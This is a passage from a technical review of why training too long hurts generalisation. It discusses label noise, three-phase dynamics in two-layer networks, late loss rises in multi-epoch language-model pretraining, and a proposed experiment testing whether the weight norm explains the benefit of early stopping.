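The lower bound depends on an unusual test distribution. Each test input contains the noise patch of a training example plus fresh noise. The reused patch represents misleading features that recur in real data. A network that has memorised the patch of an example with a flipped label therefore repeats the mistake on test inputs that contain that patch. If the test inputs had only fresh noise, memorising the patches could do much less damage.

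Han and colleagues also trained VGG, a deeper convolutional network, on two CIFAR10 classes with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the flipped examples first dropped and then rose to 100%. It did consistently worse on test images than the same network trained on clean labels, but this gap doesn't measure how much accuracy early stopping would have recovered.

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) analyse a two-layer network with $N$ hidden units under the squared loss, where the response is noisy and depends on a single direction of the input. They find three phases when the network starts from small weights.

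1. In a time that doesn't depend on $N$, the network learns the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together.
2. From then until a time of order $N$, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant.
3. After that, the network fits the noise. The test error rises to that of a kernel method that makes no use of the direction, so the network has in effect unlearned it.

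Wider networks therefore start to overfit later. This doesn't explain the result of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, whose large networks had already fitted the random labels. Montanari and Urbani derive their account using a method from statistical physics and a Gaussian approximation of the network, and they support it with two rigorous results.

Montanari and Urbani also plot the 1-norm of the output weights beside the errors. The hidden units have input weights of length 1, so this corresponds to the 1-norm that Zhang and Yu use for boosting, with single hidden units as the base class. The norm stays bounded in the first phase, grows in the second and reaches order $\sqrt N$ when the network fits the noise. The number of examples is proportional to $N$ times the input dimension, so the complexity term $R_m(S)$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$. The product of the norm and $R_m(S)$ is therefore small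 until the norm reaches order $\sqrt N$, which is when they see the gap between training and test error open up. This result fits the norm account better than the others in this section.

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) identifies the distance between the final and initial weights as a key feature behind a network's robustness to noise. In its experiments, when a four-layer network was trained on handwritten digits with corrupted labels and stopped early, it even corrected those labels.

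### Late harm without label noise

Training too long can also hurt performance when the labels are clean. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on fixed collections of 10 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). At a fixed model size, the loss on new text was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their lowest loss on new text in fewer epochs, whereas Montanari and Urbani find the opposite trend for wider two-layer networks.

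Text is noisy because the preceding words don't determine the next one. But in the theory of Yang and colleagues, error rises late in training even when the targets are noiseless. Their model is a linear predictor on random features with as many parameters as examples. The late error comes from the random choice of features, which makes separately trained models disagree. It grows like the square root of the training time. Averaging the predictions of several models reduces this part of the error and, depending on the target, moves the best stopping time later or leaves it nearly unchanged. In the language experiments, averaging four models gave a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than a single model of twice the width trained with the same total compute.

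In the theory, the unlimited growth appears only when the number of parameters equals the number of examples, so it can't account for every late rise in test error seen in practice. Still, it means that such a rise alone doesn't show that a model is fitting noisy labels.

### A direct test of the norm account

Apart from Montanari and Urbani, these researchers report little about how the norm changes with the test error. Zhang and Yu plot the total step size, which gives only an upper limit on the norm. Wu and colleagues prove that the Euclidean norm of the stopped weights is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of a matching ridge solution, but they plot their errors against training time. Han and colleagues track the signal and noise parts of the weights separately, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová record errors and training losses.

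Plotting the norm would help but wouldn't settle the question, because the norm, the fitted noise and the training time usually grow together. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel model, the norm of a predictor that starts from zero grows throughout training, because the fitted share of every component keeps rising. When $b$ is at least $b_c$, the test error falls the whole time, so a growing norm is not harmful in itself.

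A direct test has to hold the norm fixed while training goes on. Zhang and Yu's one-input problem is a good place to start, because there we can read the 1-norm off the fitted curve as its total rise and fall plus the size of its value at the right-hand end. One would run boosting three times on the same sample:

- stop at the lowest test error and record the norm
- continue for many more rounds, but scale the ensemble down whenever its norm exceeds the recorded value
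- continue without a limit

If stopping helps because it limits the norm, the second run should stay about as good as the first however long it lasts. If the second run's error climbs towards the third's, the order in which boosting fits the data must matter too. In the earlier comparison, gradient descent and ridge regression had errors that differed by a factor of nearly two at equal norms, which suggests that the second run would do somewhat worse than the first.

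For logistic regression, the same experiment could use the inequality of Paik and colleagues, which bounds the norm of the weights at each total step size. Comparing the measured norm with this bound would show what fraction of it the weights reach before the test error starts to rise.

For networks, the natural candidate is the two-layer convolutional network that got worse late in the image experiments. After each step, one would pull its weights back to within the distance from their starting point that they had reached at the best stopping time. The deeper networks need a different measure because they use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Multiplying the weights that feed into it by ten leaves the predictions unchanged, so the raw norm is meaningless. With a measure that ignores such rescaling, one could check whether a large network fits the 1,400 random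 labels with less extra norm than a small one. If it takes just as much and the large network's test error still doesn't rise, the norm can't be what makes the small networks worse.
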